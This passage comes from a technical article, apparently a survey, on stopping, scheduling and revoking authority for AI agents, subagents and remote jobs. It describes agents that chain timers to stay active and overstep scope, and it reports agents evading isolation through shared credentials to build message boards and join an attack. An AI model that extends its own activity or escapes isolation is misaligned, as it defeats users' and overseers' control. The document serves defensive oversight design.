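- Each job has a time-to-live, but this is not a lease. Once it runs out, the server may mark the job as failed and delete the record, and nothing requires the work itself to stop.
- The harness may delete everything it knows about a job as soon as it has requested cancellation. A harness that cares about quiescence should keep the ID, because the protocol has no way to list jobs, and without the ID it can't check whether one is still running.

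A job can also request input after the agent's turn has ended. A reply might allow the job to commit an effect, so the harness should show the request to the user instead of letting the model answer.

Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol for agents that delegate work to one another, offers a similarly limited guarantee. According to the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, the server will try to cancel a task, but "success is not guaranteed". It returns the task with its updated state, and "canceled" is one of four final states. Whether that status is stronger evidence than an empty reply depends on the implementation. According to *Cancel Agent Task*, part of the documentation for the agent framework Agno, the returned "canceled" status acknowledges the intent to cancel but doesn't prove that an active worker has stopped. According to Google Cloud's *Package a2a.v1*, developers should expect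 no more updates for a task after a supported cancellation, but a job can keep changing things without sending updates.

Genkit, Google's framework for building AI applications, separates the request to stop a run from the result more clearly. Genkit's *Background execution* describes agent runs that continue after the client disconnects. An abort changes the run's status from "pending" to "aborting" and returns the earlier status, so a successful abort of an active run returns "pending". The worker then detects the change, stops, and records "aborted". A harness that waits for "aborted" has evidence from the worker that the run stopped.

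If the harness's wait for a run times out, the run itself continues. Anyone with access can also resume an aborted run from its last completed round of tool calls, so the harness has to prevent cancelled tasks from restarting.

| System | Reply to a cancellation | What the reply establishes |
|---|---|---|
| MCP Tasks | An empty acknowledgement | The server received the request |
| A2A | The task with its updated state | The server accepted or tried the cancellation; in Agno, even "canceled" means no more than that |
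| Genkit | The status before the abort | The server recorded the abort; "aborted" comes later, once the worker has stopped |

A harness therefore cannot kill a remote job on its own. It can keep the turn open until the job reaches a final status, or it can list the job as unfinished and show the user "cancellation requested". Even a final status is only what the server reports, and these protocols alone cannot prove that no remote effect remains.

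### When the finish notice arrives

A command left running in the background often finishes while the agent is idle. Joshi believes, from testing other harnesses, that a common approach is to start a new turn when the harness is notified that the command has finished. If a build has failed, this lets the agent read the errors and fix them. But it also means that a command the agent started can make it active again after the user thinks it has stopped.

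A notice that a command has finished should not count as an authorised start by default. If it did, an agent could keep a task going indefinitely by launching a command that waits ten minutes, then launching another each time it woke. Luiz_Gabriel describes a similar case in which a timer ran out and the agent started a new timer and another command. The task may still have been open, so the report doesn't establish a violation, but it shows how such a chain could form without any intent to evade a rule.

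The simplest safe design shows the notice to the user and doesn't call the model until the user replies. If a summary would help, the harness can call the model to write one, without giving it any tools that change things. The user can also authorise a next step in advance, such as "if the build passes, publish it to the test server". The notice then counts as a start for that step only, once. The new turn must not add entries to the list of permitted work, or the chain could begin again.

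Joshi also recommends that a turn count as watched only if a message from the user started it, and that anything needing approval in an unwatched turn be refused immediately. If a build finishes at night and starts a new turn, the agent then can't act on the authority of a user who has gone home. The restriction doesn't cover actions that the agent may take without asking, so a harness that relies on it alone could still let the agent edit files overnight.

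## Scheduled and event-triggered work

A user asks an agent at 5 pm to email a sales summary every morning at 8. The agent creates a timer, confirms it and ends its turn. It will send an email in 15 hours, but a tester who checked for running processes and unfinished tool calls would find none and conclude that the agent had stopped.

### What can wake an idle agent

A timer is only one of several mechanisms that can give an idle agent another turn:

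- A cron entry starts work at set times, and a reminder does so once.
- A heartbeat (unrelated to the signals that a watchdog listens for) wakes the agent at regular intervals to look for anything that needs doing.
- A webhook wakes it when something happens elsewhere, such as a failed build.
- A queued message is one that somebody sent while the agent was busy. It may start the next turn.
- A restart hook gives a finished or interrupted agent another turn, for example after a crash.

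Switching off the scheduler doesn't stop all event-triggered work. In OpenClaw, heartbeats are now ordinary scheduled jobs, but according to its *Heartbeat migration*, follow-ups from hooks, background commands and restarts don't need the scheduler.

Queued messages are easy to overlook because the user wrote them. Joshi requires each one to reach the model exactly once, even if the harness restarts. Suppose a user types "then send it to the client" while the agent is working, sees a mistake in the document and presses Stop. If the message is still in the queue, it can start a new turn that sends the document anyway. A stop should therefore hold the queue until the user confirms its contents.

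### How three products handle schedules

Claude Code has timers that belong to a session and cloud tasks that run on Anthropic's servers. ChatGPT and OpenClaw each keep one list of scheduled work.

| Product | Who creates a schedule | How to find and stop it | When it ends | If the conversation closes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, session timers | The user, or Claude through a tool | Ask Claude to list or cancel it | Recurring timers expire after seven days | It stops firing; most timers return if the user resumes the session |
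| Claude Code, cloud tasks | The user, on a web page or through Claude | A web page with an on/off switch | One-time tasks end after their run; others continue until switched off | It keeps running, even with the computer off |
| ChatGPT | The user, and in one case the product | The Scheduled page | When the user deletes it or a set end condition is met | It pauses if the user deletes or archives the chat |
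| OpenClaw | The user, or the agent through a tool | A list in the interface or on the command line | One-time jobs end after success; others continue until disabled or removed | It keeps running after deletion, but archiving disables it |

Anthropic says the seven-day limit bounds how long a forgotten loop can run. An hourly loop can still run about 168 times in that period. If the user doesn't set an interval, Claude chooses a delay between one minute and one hour after each run, or ends the loop when the task is complete. If Claude does neither, the harness runs it again about 20 minutes later and ends the loop only if that run also sets no new time. This keeps a useful loop from ending by accident, but it also gives another run to an agent that stopped without ending its loop.

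Closing a window may not stop the work either. In a background session, pressing Ctrl+C twice detaches the user but leaves the loop running, while pressing Esc beforehand stops the loop. According to OpenClaw's *Manage automations*, the dialog for deleting a conversation includes a warning that linked jobs may continue.

OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT* lists a limit of 3 to 15 active tasks per user, depending on their plan. Tasks triggered by events in Gmail, Slack or GitHub can run up to 30 times an hour and 720 times a day in total. The daily limit is redundant, because 24 hours at the hourly limit is 720 runs. Connecting a financial account can also add a task called "Weekly finances update" that the user never created.

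### Whose idea was the timer?

In Claude Code and OpenClaw, a user can ask for a schedule in plain words, and the model makes the tool call that creates it. An entry in the scheduler therefore doesn't show whether the user asked for it or the agent created it on its own.

When a user makes similar requests several times, OpenClaw's agent offers to schedule the task, restates the plan in plain language and waits for the user to confirm. OpenClaw's *How automations work* says this confirmation prevents anything from being scheduled without the user's knowledge. But it describes the procedure as guidance for the model, so a model that skipped the question could still create the job if its tool permissions allowed it.

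OpenClaw has a stronger control for watchers, which are long-running commands whose output wakes the agent. If the operator has set command execution to always ask, the Gateway (OpenClaw's central program) doesn't save a runnable watcher until the user approves that command. OpenClaw's *Automation schedules* adds that the user can't later approve a request they declined or let expire.

Users and agents sometimes share control of a timer. A user may ask for regular checks and let the agent decide when the next one is due. OpenClaw lets the user set a minimum and maximum gap between these checks. If the agent proposes a time outside those limits, OpenClaw moves it to the nearest permitted time.

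The plain rule, G(a → (¬e S u)), can't distinguish the user's timers from the agent's. If only the user's messages count as *u*, the 8 am summary is a violation, because the turn ended at 5 pm and the user has written nothing since. If every timer that fires also counts as *u*, the rule allows the summary but also any other action, because a chain of timers could keep the agent authorised, as a chain of finish notices could.

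### The wake-up record

The repair is to count a wake-up as a start only if it carries a record that the user approved before the end signal. The record states a scope, an expiry and a maximum number of runs. For a record *q*, let *g(q)* mean that the harness stores the user's approval, *v(q)* that someone revokes it, *w(q)* that the harness starts a run under it, and *e(q)* that the run ends. The record lasts for a time *D* and allows *N* runs. Three rules then apply to every record:

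G(g(q) → (¬e S u))

G(w(q) → ((¬v(q) S≤D g(q)) ∧ #w(q) ≤ N))

G(a(x,q) → ((¬e(q) S w(q)) ∧ (¬v(q) S≤D g(q)) ∧ x ∈ scope(q)))

The first rule lets the harness store a record only during a turn that the user started. If the agent proposes a schedule and ends its turn, the user's "yes" starts a new turn in which the harness can store the schedule. Filling in a form on a settings page also counts as a request. A run that a timer started contains no *u*, so it can't create records, including ones that would schedule more runs.

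The second rule allows a run only if the record has not expired, been revoked or been used up. The term #w(q) is the number of runs started under *q*, including the current one. Past-time temporal logic has no counter, but nested operators can express the limit for any fixed *N*. For example, a third run has started exactly when w ∧ Y O(w ∧ Y O w) is true. The extended rule is therefore still a safety property, and a monitor can use a counter instead of the long formula.

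The third rule allows an effect *x* only if a run is open, the record is live and *x* is within the scope. Revoking the record therefore stops even a run in progress, and a run that starts just before the record expires can't continue after it does.

A woken run's permission must come from the record, which is its root grant, rather than from the conversation where the user approved the run. That conversation has ended, so if the permission came from it, the rule that every parent task must be open would block every scheduled run. A product must also define whether deleting the conversation revokes the record. ChatGPT and OpenClaw handle this in opposite ways, as the table shows.

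For each record, the monitor stores:

- an identity that it never reuses, with who approved the record and when
- the trigger, such as an hourly timer or one particular webhook
- the scope, and a fingerprint of the instructions (a short code that changes if the text changes)
- the expiry, the maximum number of runs and the number already used
- whether anyone has revoked it, and whether a run is open.

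The monitor can delete expired records because it treats unknown records as invalid. It must save the count to disk, because if a crash reset the count to zero, the agent would get a new allowance.

The fingerprint ties the approval to what the user read. Lecture slides from UT Austin describe approval as a capability with a limited lifetime, which the system rejects if it has expired, its content has changed or it has already been used. A scheduled task must use its approval several times, so a counter replaces the ban on reuse. OpenClaw tries to bind an approved script to its file and refuses the run if the file changes before the run starts. Claude Code instead applies edits to *loop.md*, a file of default instructions for loops, on the next run. This makes it convenient for a user to refine the instructions, but an agent that can edit the file can also change what its next run does.

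### An hourly check and a second timer

On Monday at 09:00, a user asks an agent to check an order's status every hour for 24 hours and report any change. The record allows 24 runs, which can only read the order page and message the user. It expires on Tuesday at 09:45 because timers can start late (Claude Code can start an hourly timer up to 30 minutes late) and the last run needs time to finish. During the fourth run, the agent decides that hourly checks are too slow and sets a second timer for every 20 minutes.

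| Time | Event | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mon 09:00 | The user approves the record | Stored |
| Mon 09:01 | The turn ends | The conversation is closed to effects |
| Mon 10:00 | The hourly timer fires | Admitted as run 1 |
| Mon 13:00 | The hourly timer fires; the agent sets its second timer | Admitted as run 4; the new timer has no record |
| Mon 13:20 | The second timer fires | Refused |
| Mon 14:00 | Both timers fire | The hourly run is admitted as run 5; the other is refused |
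| Mon 15:00 | The agent tries to email the supplier during run 6 | The run is admitted, but the email is refused as out of scope |
| Tue 09:00 | Both timers fire | The hourly run is admitted as run 24; the other is refused |
| Tue 10:00 | Both timers fire | Both are refused; the record has expired and its runs are used up |

By 09:00 on Tuesday, the rule has allowed 24 runs and blocked 60. It would have allowed none if only the user's messages counted as starts, and all 84 if every timer did, in which case the second timer would continue indefinitely.

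The scheduler, not the agent, must attach the record's identity to each wake-up. If the agent could label its second timer with the approved record, the two timers would use four runs an hour. The total would stay within the cap, but the remaining 20 runs would be used up by 18:00 and the order would go unchecked overnight. The harness should tell the user about the refused timer, because more frequent checks may be a good idea and the user can approve them with a new record.

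### Webhooks, missed runs and restarts

A webhook usually carries text, such as an error report, that the user can't have approved in advance. The record covers only the trigger and the response to it. Anthropic gives each cloud task with an API trigger its own access token, which can start only that task. Any text sent with the request arrives in a wrapper that labels it as untrusted and instructs Claude not to follow instructions inside it unless the task's saved prompt says to. Because the wrapper works only if the model obeys it, the scope, which doesn't depend on the model's obedience, should exclude anything that would be dangerous in response to a forged alert. The monitor should also store each event's ID until the record expires, because a sender may deliver the same event twice.

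Timers can come due while the machine is off. By default, OpenClaw catches up on recurring jobs it missed while the Gateway was offline, unless an operator sets it to skip them. Claude Code's session timers don't catch up on runs they missed while the session was closed. Each run needs a latest start time in addition to the record's expiry date, because a record that lasts a month would still let a missed Friday job run on Monday.

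After a crash, the harness has to distinguish interrupted work from work the user stopped. OpenClaw retries an interrupted agent job once if its timed schedule is unchanged and it has not yet delivered anything. If the user pressed Stop, OpenClaw doesn't retry the job. OpenClaw asks the retrying agent to check what it had already done but doesn't guarantee that each effect happens only once, so the retry should count against the record's maximum.

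OpenClaw also handles the end of an isolated scheduled run well. After the run, the Gateway refuses any new turn in the run's session, and a leftover command that finishes later can't wake the agent. But that command may keep running, so the gate still has to block its effects.

### When nobody is watching

Joshi's rule that only a user's message makes a turn watched has to apply to each turn separately. If the harness marks the whole chat as watched, a single message from the user marks it permanently. A notice that a usage limit has reset might then start a turn hours later with the user's authority, while the user is asleep.

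Joshi lists other ways an unwatched turn could gain authority. A scheduled prompt might run a settings command that adds a permission, or an agent might schedule a run with more permissions than it has. OpenClaw's *Automation payloads* describes a defence against the second. A job that an agent creates can use only the tools that were available in the turn that created it, and the agent can't add others.

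When an unwatched run reaches an action that needs approval, some products refuse it immediately, as Joshi recommends. Docker's "restricted" mode for unattended agents runs calls it classifies as safe and denies the rest without asking, unless a custom rule overrides the denial. By default, OpenClaw blocks an action that needs approval if it can't reach an interface where a person could respond.

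ChatGPT instead pauses the task until the user reviews the action, and OpenClaw also waits if it can deliver the request to a connected device. Waiting preserves the work, but the effect may commit at any hour. In the order example, suppose a run requests approval at 03:00 on Tuesday to send a message, and the user approves it at 10:00. The record expired at 09:45, so the third rule blocks the message and the user has to approve a new record.

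OpenClaw's "Always allow" button lets later runs of the same job repeat the action without asking. This permission adds to what the user originally approved, so it should expire no later than the record.

A saved prompt can't answer an approval request. Anthropic treats the prompt of a cloud task as a genuine assignment but not as consent during the run, because it proves only that an authorised session stored it earlier. Anthropic gives the routines that Claude runs in chat channels "the same permissions as a typed request". This wording describes what a routine can access and doesn't necessarily mean that its prompt counts as consent, though a user could easily assume that it does.

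Joshi acknowledges that refusing at once requires redesigning automations to make decisions without asking. An overnight job that hits a usage limit will resume with fewer permissions and may refuse commands it ran an hour earlier. Crewroom passed the matching item on Joshi's checklist, although Joshi rates the rule itself as believed but not fully tested.

### When the task changes

A scheduled agent may start doing different work while still pursuing the user's goal. Suppose the hourly check shows that the supplier has cancelled the order. Buying the same goods elsewhere would serve the user's purpose, but the user approved only checking and reporting.

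Soto (2026), in *When One Task Becomes Another*, argues that agents with a legitimate goal can find workarounds that exceed the authority given for the original task. Soto proposes requiring fresh authorisation whenever the task changes materially. A system outside the agent must decide whether to grant it, because otherwise the agent's drive to complete the work would determine the decision.

Deciding which changes are material is difficult. The wake-up record provides a mechanical rule, since any effect outside its scope needs a new record. This works well for a short list of actions but badly for a broad scope such as "maintain the website", which could cover both fixing a typo and replacing every page. Where command execution requires approval, OpenClaw's watchers need fresh approval for a change to the command, its working directory or the output the watcher looks for, but not for unrelated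 edits to the job's instructions. The user's approval therefore covers what wakes the agent better than what the agent does next.

Claude Code leaves more of the decision to the model. If a user types `/loop` with no prompt, Claude continues unfinished work, looks after the current branch's pull request, and then, if nothing else is pending, runs clean-up passes such as bug hunts. The built-in instructions allow irreversible actions, such as deleting files, only when they continue something already authorised in the conversation. Under Soto's proposal, the harness, not Claude, would check whether a deletion meets that condition.

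### The case for proactive agents

Much useful work happens when nobody is there to ask for it. Anthropic's examples include an agent that investigates an alert and drafts a fix for an engineer to review, and one that tests each new release and posts a recommendation before the deployment window closes. OpenClaw's *Standing orders* argues that unless an agent has lasting authority to act, people forget routine work and the user becomes the bottleneck. Each order sets out a scope, triggers, points that need approval and reasons to ask for help. A wake-up record could hold or refer to all of these.

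The main disagreement is over expiry. OpenClaw describes a standing order's authority as permanent. In one example, the owner reviews every social media post for 30 days, after which the agent has standing approval. The agent's permission therefore widens with time, even if nobody has looked at the posts.

Expiry can also do harm. If an agent restarts a failed web service every night, a record that lapses unnoticed may leave the service down until morning. OpenClaw makes a similar argument for enabling jobs when they are created. An enabled job that fails records the error and notifies its owner, whereas a disabled job never runs and leaves no error to explain why. Frequent renewals have a drawback too. Joshi saw signs that too many harmless approval requests push people towards the most permissive mode.

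Both problems are manageable if the harness warns the user before a record expires and reports any run it refuses afterwards. How long a record lasts can depend on the risk. A weekly report sent only to its owner could have a record that lasts a year and allows 52 runs, which the user would approve once. An agent that can spend money or write to customers should have a much shorter record.

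## Subagents and work handed to other systems

An agent organising a workshop starts one subagent to book a room, another to check the guest list, and a third to email the invitations. If the user presses Stop, the harness can end the parent's turn immediately, but the subagents may keep running because each has its own model loop and tools, and often its own machine. OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec makes the parent responsible for its subagents, but a parent that has crashed can't tell them to stop. To enforce the rule that an action is allowed only while every task above it is open, the harness has to find all the work that came from the user's request, including messages that no agent has read yet.

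### What current frameworks stop

In *AIRLOCK*, Zhan, Forough and colleagues (2026) found that stopping one agent often failed to stop others from acting on its faulty output. Their scripted workflows had seven agents across three sites, one of which produced a faulty output. With Google's software for the A2A protocol, cancelling the faulty agent prevented all further faulty actions in only 12 of 42 runs. Agents that had already read the output took all the faulty actions that were not prevented. Cancelling everything prevented further faulty actions in all 42 runs but saved none of the work that the fault had put at risk.

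Airlock is designed to save healthy work during an incident, so it treats losing that work as a serious problem. Once a task has ended, there is usually nothing left to save, so cancelling everything is the right response. A2A has no single command for this, so the operator has to know about every server, list the tasks on each one, and cancel them one by one.

Zhan and colleagues also compared the stop controls of seven frameworks and protocols, using their documentation and released software:

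| Framework or protocol | What an operator can stop | What happens to work already under way |
|---|---|---|
| A2A | One task at a time | The server tries to cancel it, without a guarantee |
| LangGraph | One run, or several together | The run's worker stops, but a tool call may have started |
| AutoGen | A run, or the whole runtime | Asynchronous tools stop; synchronous tools and the current message finish |
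| CrewAI | Nothing; it has only time and iteration limits | Checks and human review come after the work |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | A streamed run, now or after the current turn | Asynchronous tools stop at their next pause; synchronous tools continue |
| MCP | A request or a task | The receiver may ignore the cancellation |
| Semantic Kernel | An orchestration (experimental), or the whole runtime | Agents that have already received messages continue |

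None of the seven can find the agents that have received a given output. Some offer rollback, but rolling back can cause new effects. When Zhan and colleagues rolled LangGraph back to a checkpoint from before the fault, it avoided further faulty actions but repeated 25 external actions.

### No child outlives its parent

Structured concurrency is a simple remedy that several programming languages support. A program may start parallel work only inside a block, and the block can't finish until all of that work has. Python's `TaskGroup` follows this pattern. Let K(k) be the set of tasks that task *k* started. The rule for subagents is then:

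G ∀k (e(k) → ∀j ∈ K(k): ¬(¬e(j) S u(j)))

A task may end only after every task it started has closed. This is the same policy as holding a turn open for tool calls, applied to subagents, and it needs a time limit for the same reason.

Khan traces effects that occur after cancellation to a problem that designers of remote procedure calls faced about forty years ago, when a caller could crash and leave its computation running elsewhere. Khan considers a better concurrency model useful for new frameworks but not for existing ones, which would need new foundations. Such a model also addresses only cancellation, so an action can still go ahead while approval is pending, and a resumed step can still repeat its effect.

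The block also covers only work that the program can track. If a subagent puts a message in another company's queue, the call returns as soon as the queue accepts the message. The block then closes normally, even though the message will start more work later.

Similarly, killing a subagent doesn't recall requests it has already sent. *Multi-Agent Computer Use* (Koh, Salakhutdinov and Fried, 2026) describes a manager model that runs up to four subagents in parallel, each on its own virtual machine. With Claude Opus 4.6 as the manager, this raised success on a benchmark of long web tasks from 8.5% to 34.0%, so developers have good reason to use subagents. When the manager cancels one, the program kills its subprocess, marks its part of the plan as cancelled and lets dependent parts go ahead. This stops the subagent even if its model would have ignored an instruction to stop. But if the subagent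 has just submitted an order form, the web server already has it, and the "cancelled" label doesn't record whether the order went through.

### A message that every check misses

The parent in the workshop example could instead wait for its subagents and check each in turn. Suppose the mail agent finishes at 10 seconds and the parent checks it at 11. At 12, the list agent notices a missing guest, messages the mail agent to invite that person, and finishes. At 13, the parent checks the list agent and the booking agent and finds both idle, so it ends the task at 14. The message reaches the mail agent at 16, and the mail agent sends another invitation two seconds after the task ended. Each check was accurate when the parent made it, but none covered the message in transit.

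Jeff Kramer and Jeff Magee distinguished passive components from quiescent ones in 1990, when they studied how to replace parts of a distributed system without shutting it down. A component is passive if it has no unfinished transaction of its own and won't start one, though it still serves requests from others. It is quiescent if it also isn't serving any request and no other component has sent or will send a request that needs it. At 11 seconds the mail agent was passive but not quiescent, because the list agent could still write to it. A component can become passive by itself, but whether it is quiescent also depends on every component that might call on it.

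Termination detection means deciding when a whole group of processes has finished. Mittal, Venkatesan and Peri define termination as the state in which every process is passive (idle) and every channel between processes is empty.

### Acknowledgements that form a tree

The classic method comes from Dijkstra and Scholten, in *Termination detection for diffusing computations*, published in 1980. Work begins with one message from outside and spreads, since any node that has received a message may send others. The receiver must eventually acknowledge each message with a signal. Every node keeps two numbers:

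- *D* is the number of messages it has sent that are still unacknowledged.
- *C* is the number of messages it has received and not yet acknowledged.

Each node must keep C > 0 ∨ D = 0 true at all times. It may therefore send an acknowledgement only under this condition:

C > 1 ∨ (C = 1 ∧ D = 0)

A subagent must send its last acknowledgement to the node that woke it. It may acknowledge later messages at any time, but it must not acknowledge the message that woke it until it has finished its own work and received acknowledgements for all the messages it sent. After that, it must not send anything until a new message arrives.

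Here is the workshop example again, with the same message in transit:

| Time | Event | Parent's *D* | List agent's *D* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | The parent starts three subagents | 3 | 0 |
| 10 s | The mail agent finishes and acknowledges its start | 2 | 0 |
| 12 s | The list agent messages the mail agent and finishes its own work | 2 | 1 |
| 13 s | The booking agent finishes and acknowledges its start | 1 | 1 |
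| 16 s | The mail agent receives the message and sends the invitation | 1 | 1 |
| 17 s | The mail agent acknowledges the message | 1 | 0 |
| 18 s | The list agent acknowledges its start | 0 | 0 |
| 19 s | The parent signals completion, and the harness records the end | 0 | 0 |

At 14 seconds, when the simple checks ended the task, the parent's *D* is still 1. The list agent is idle but can't acknowledge the message that started it, because nobody has acknowledged the message it sent. So the extra invitation goes out while the task is still open.

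Dijkstra and Scholten proved that the final signal never comes too early. Each node with *C* above zero is linked to the node that woke it, and these links form a tree with the user at its root. A message in transit counts towards its sender's *D*, so its sender can't leave the tree. A node that leaves has *D* = 0, so it has no nodes below it. When the parent agent leaves, the tree is empty and no work remains. They also proved that the final signal eventually comes if each node sends a finite number of messages.

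The method requires one acknowledgement per message. It detects when work has ended but doesn't stop it. If a subagent crashes, its acknowledgement never arrives. The parent won't falsely report that it has finished, but its task stays open unless a deadline closes it.

### Counting messages

Friedemann Mattern's *Algorithms for distributed termination detection* (1987) uses message counts and allows messages to take any finite time and arrive out of order. Suppose the parent in the workshop example also asks each subagent how many messages it has sent and received. The parent has sent three messages and the list agent has sent one, for a total of four. The three subagents have received one each, so one message is still in transit.

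A single count of messages can still mislead, because the agents report at different times. Suppose the parent has sent one message to each of three agents. It asks the booking agent for its counts first, and the booking agent, which is idle, reports one received and none sent. The list agent then writes to the booking agent, which wakes up, writes to the mail agent and keeps working. When the parent asks the other two, the list agent reports one received and one sent, and the mail agent reports two received and none sent. With the parent's three, the totals are four sent and four received, although the booking agent is still busy. The totals match because the booking agent reported before it received one message and sent another, so both totals are one too low.

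Mattern's four-counter method totals the messages sent and received, then repeats the count after the first has finished. The work has ended if every agent was idle when it first reported and all four totals are equal. In the example, the second count gives at least five messages sent, so the parent keeps waiting.

To see why this works, take any moment *t* between the two counts, and let S(t) and R(t) be the true totals then. Totals never fall, and agents can't receive more messages than they have sent, so:

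R₁ ≤ R(t) ≤ S(t) ≤ S₂

If R₁ = S₂, all four quantities are equal and no message was in transit at *t*. No agent received anything between its two reports, so no idle agent woke up.

Both methods assume that only a message can wake an idle process. Under that assumption, termination is permanent, so a late report that the system has terminated is still correct. The assumption fails for AI agents, because a timer, a stored credential or a reservation at a provider can still lead to an effect when every process is idle and every channel is empty.

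### A queue message that survives three stops

*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) defines root-scoped quiescence as the state in which a root grant can no longer cause an effect. Whether a system meets this definition doesn't depend on which processes are running.

In the paper's main example, a remote worker serves two root grants, and a controller wants to shut down the first. Work under that grant has put a message in a durable queue and made a reservation with a provider. The controller cancels the task, receives a success reply, revokes the token that started the work, and then sees the local process exit. But the queue accepted the message before the cancellation, so the worker can still read it and turn the reservation into a purchase.

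A cancellation reply, a token revocation and a process exit each cover less than the authority the agent delegated. As with other remote cancellations, the reply doesn't prove that the work stopped. Revocation disables one token, but not credentials derived from it or requests that a provider has already accepted. The exit shows only that one process has ended.

Zhan and colleagues describe an incident in which stopping the running agents wasn't enough. In July 2026, during internal cybersecurity evaluations at OpenAI, agents that should have been isolated from one another used shared credentials for a software repository to create a message board. OpenAI halted the experiments and wiped the repository. Within two days, newly started agents had built another board, on which about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them then joined an attack on Hugging Face,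 a site that hosts AI models. These agents were new, so their activity wasn't left over from the halted experiments, but the halt had evidently left them a way to communicate.

### Retiring a root grant

Zhu and Wang keep root grants in a ledger, where each grant has an epoch, a version number that only ever increases. Shutting down a grant takes five steps:

1. The ledger makes a cut. In one durable transaction, it retires the grant's current epoch and freezes two lists. One, the manifest, names every machine, provider and channel that the grant's work can reach. The other names every handoff sent under that epoch before the cut. Nobody can issue or delegate new authority under the old epoch after this.
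2. Each provider on the manifest installs a fence. From then on, it refuses any effect that relies on the retired epoch.
3. Each provider accounts for its carriers, meaning anything that can carry authority onward, such as a credential, a queued message, a timer, a webhook or a reservation. A carrier must be finished, unable to cause further effects, committed before the fence, or transferred to another valid grant.
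4. The providers account for every handoff on the frozen list. Each needs exactly one outcome: the destination accepted it, a fence rejected it, or it expired under an enforced deadline.
5. A verifier combines the providers' signed reports into a verdict.

Each handoff has its own identity, so the verifier can check handoffs individually rather than rely on totals like Mattern's, which can balance by accident. Let *T* be the frozen list of handoffs, *O* the handoffs that senders report, and *B* the handoffs with a recorded outcome. The verifier requires *O* = *T* = *B*, item by item, so a message that arrives twice can't hide the loss of another. If a destination accepts a handoff, the resulting work becomes a carrier there, and that provider must account for it.

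In the queue example, the message and the reservation are both carriers of the first grant. If the worker reads the message and tries to complete the purchase after the provider has installed its fence, the fence blocks the purchase. The verifier won't issue a certificate until the queue's operator has also dealt with the message.

The cut alone doesn't block effects, because a worker can still use its old authority at a provider that hasn't installed its fence. Zhu and Wang accept such an effect if the provider later issues a receipt showing that the effect came before the fence in the provider's log. To satisfy the quiescence rule as well, the harness should show "stopping" after the cut and write the end signal only once the last fence is in place. Otherwise, the certificate could cover an effect that happened after the user thought the agent had stopped.

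### A worker with two grants

Suppose the finance and sales teams have each authorised a shared worker to refresh the same dashboard. If finance withdraws its grant, the worker should be able to continue for sales. Killing everything running under finance's grant would also stop work that sales still authorises.

Each carrier's record therefore lists every minimal set of grants that would authorise it and marks the set in use. The dashboard refresh has two such sets, {finance} and {sales}. A payment that needs both teams' approval has only one, {finance, sales}, so it must stop when either grant ends.

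To continue, the dashboard refresh must switch sets in a single transaction called a rebind. The system rechecks the authorisation under the sales grant, which must be current. The remaining operation and its permitted effects must stay the same, and the system issues a single-use receipt. Subtasks don't inherit the switch automatically.

Passing work to a worker that serves someone else should require a new authorisation check, not just a changed label. Without that check, an agent could keep using a cancelled user's authority through the worker.

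### Three verdicts

The verifier reaches one of three verdicts:

- "Not quiescent" means that it has evidence of a specific problem, such as a live carrier, an unsettled handoff or an effect accepted after a fence. This verdict takes priority even if other evidence is missing.
- "Indeterminate" means that it has found no such problem, but some evidence is missing, outdated or contradictory.
- "Quiescent" means that every provider has reported, every fence is in place, and the verifier can account for every carrier and handoff.

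Neither a timeout nor an agent's statement that it has stopped changes either of the other verdicts to "quiescent". An operator may accept an indeterminate result but can't present it as a confirmed stop.

Even with a certificate of quiescence, processes may still be running under other grants, the task may be unfinished, and effects from before the fences remain.

### What the proofs assume

Zhu and Wang prove nine results. The most important is that if the verifier issues a certificate, no effect under the retired grant can commit after a provider's fence, then or later. The first effect to break this guarantee would have to pass through a provider on the manifest, where a fence already in place would block it. A forgotten message can't create a way around the fence, because the verifier has matched every handoff to an outcome and every accepted handoff to a carrier.

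The proof needs nine assumptions, including that the ledger and fences survive crashes, that nobody can forge a report, and that every carrier's record names the grants it depends on. Two more assumptions, that every provider eventually responds and that every handoff reaches an outcome, ensure that a certificate eventually arrives. A permanent outage can prevent the certificate from arriving but cannot make it wrong.

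Complete registration is the hardest assumption to meet. If a developer leaves one webhook off the manifest, the verifier can issue a certificate while that webhook can still start work, even if every listed provider reports correctly and every handoff balances. The theorem still holds in that case because it covers only routes on the manifest. A single gate has the same weakness if a developer forgets to wrap a tool. Registration also becomes harder with each additional company whose services the agent uses.

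A provider can't contribute to a certificate of quiescence if it offers no complete list of pending work, no fence and no other proof of closure. The verifier would get the same evidence whether the provider had no work left from the grant or held a delayed callback that would charge a card next week. A verdict of "quiescent" would be wrong if the callback existed, while a verifier that never gave that verdict would miss the cases where no work was left. Waiting longer or using a better verifier wouldn't distinguish the two, so the correct verdict is "indeterminate".

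The operator can avoid this by choosing providers that offer a fence or an enforced expiry. A gate in front of the provider isn't enough, because it can't reveal jobs that the provider has already accepted.

### What the 17 tests show

Zhu and Wang also built a small version of the protocol and ran 17 test cases, all of which produced the outcomes they had registered. In the central comparison, a separate worker process has already scheduled an effect when the controller intervenes. The worker acknowledges a cancellation and then attempts the effect anyway.

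| What the controller did | What happened to the late effect |
|---|---|
| Cancelled only | Accepted in both cases |
| Made a cut without a fence | Accepted in the one case |
| Made a cut and installed a fence | Refused in both cases |
| The same, then restarted the ledger | Refused in the one case |
| The same, with a second process that had opened the ledger before the cut | Refused in the one case |

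The first three arrangements are otherwise alike, so comparing them shows that the fence stops the effect. The remaining cases include rebinds, lost evidence and unsettled handoffs. Both cases with insufficient evidence ended as "indeterminate".

A separately written checker agreed with all 17 outcomes. The researchers then altered recorded traces in 44 ways, for instance by moving a handoff to after the cut, and recomputed the checksums so that they wouldn't reveal the changes. The checker rejected all 44 alterations, so it must check the order and meaning of events as well as the checksums.

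These results show that the program follows its specification in the chosen cases and that the checker catches these particular alterations. They don't provide a failure rate, because the developers selected the cases and each one tests a different situation. The tests ran on one computer with no language model, network or outside provider, and the effects were inert records. No one has yet tested whether a real bank or mail service could supply the reports the protocol needs.

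Subagents that share one machine and one gate do not need the full protocol. The gate can refuse every effect whose root grant has ended, however many subagents there are, and the harness can use an acknowledgement tree to determine when to record a normal end. The full protocol becomes useful when work reaches several providers or when one worker serves several users.

### Monitoring without a shared clock

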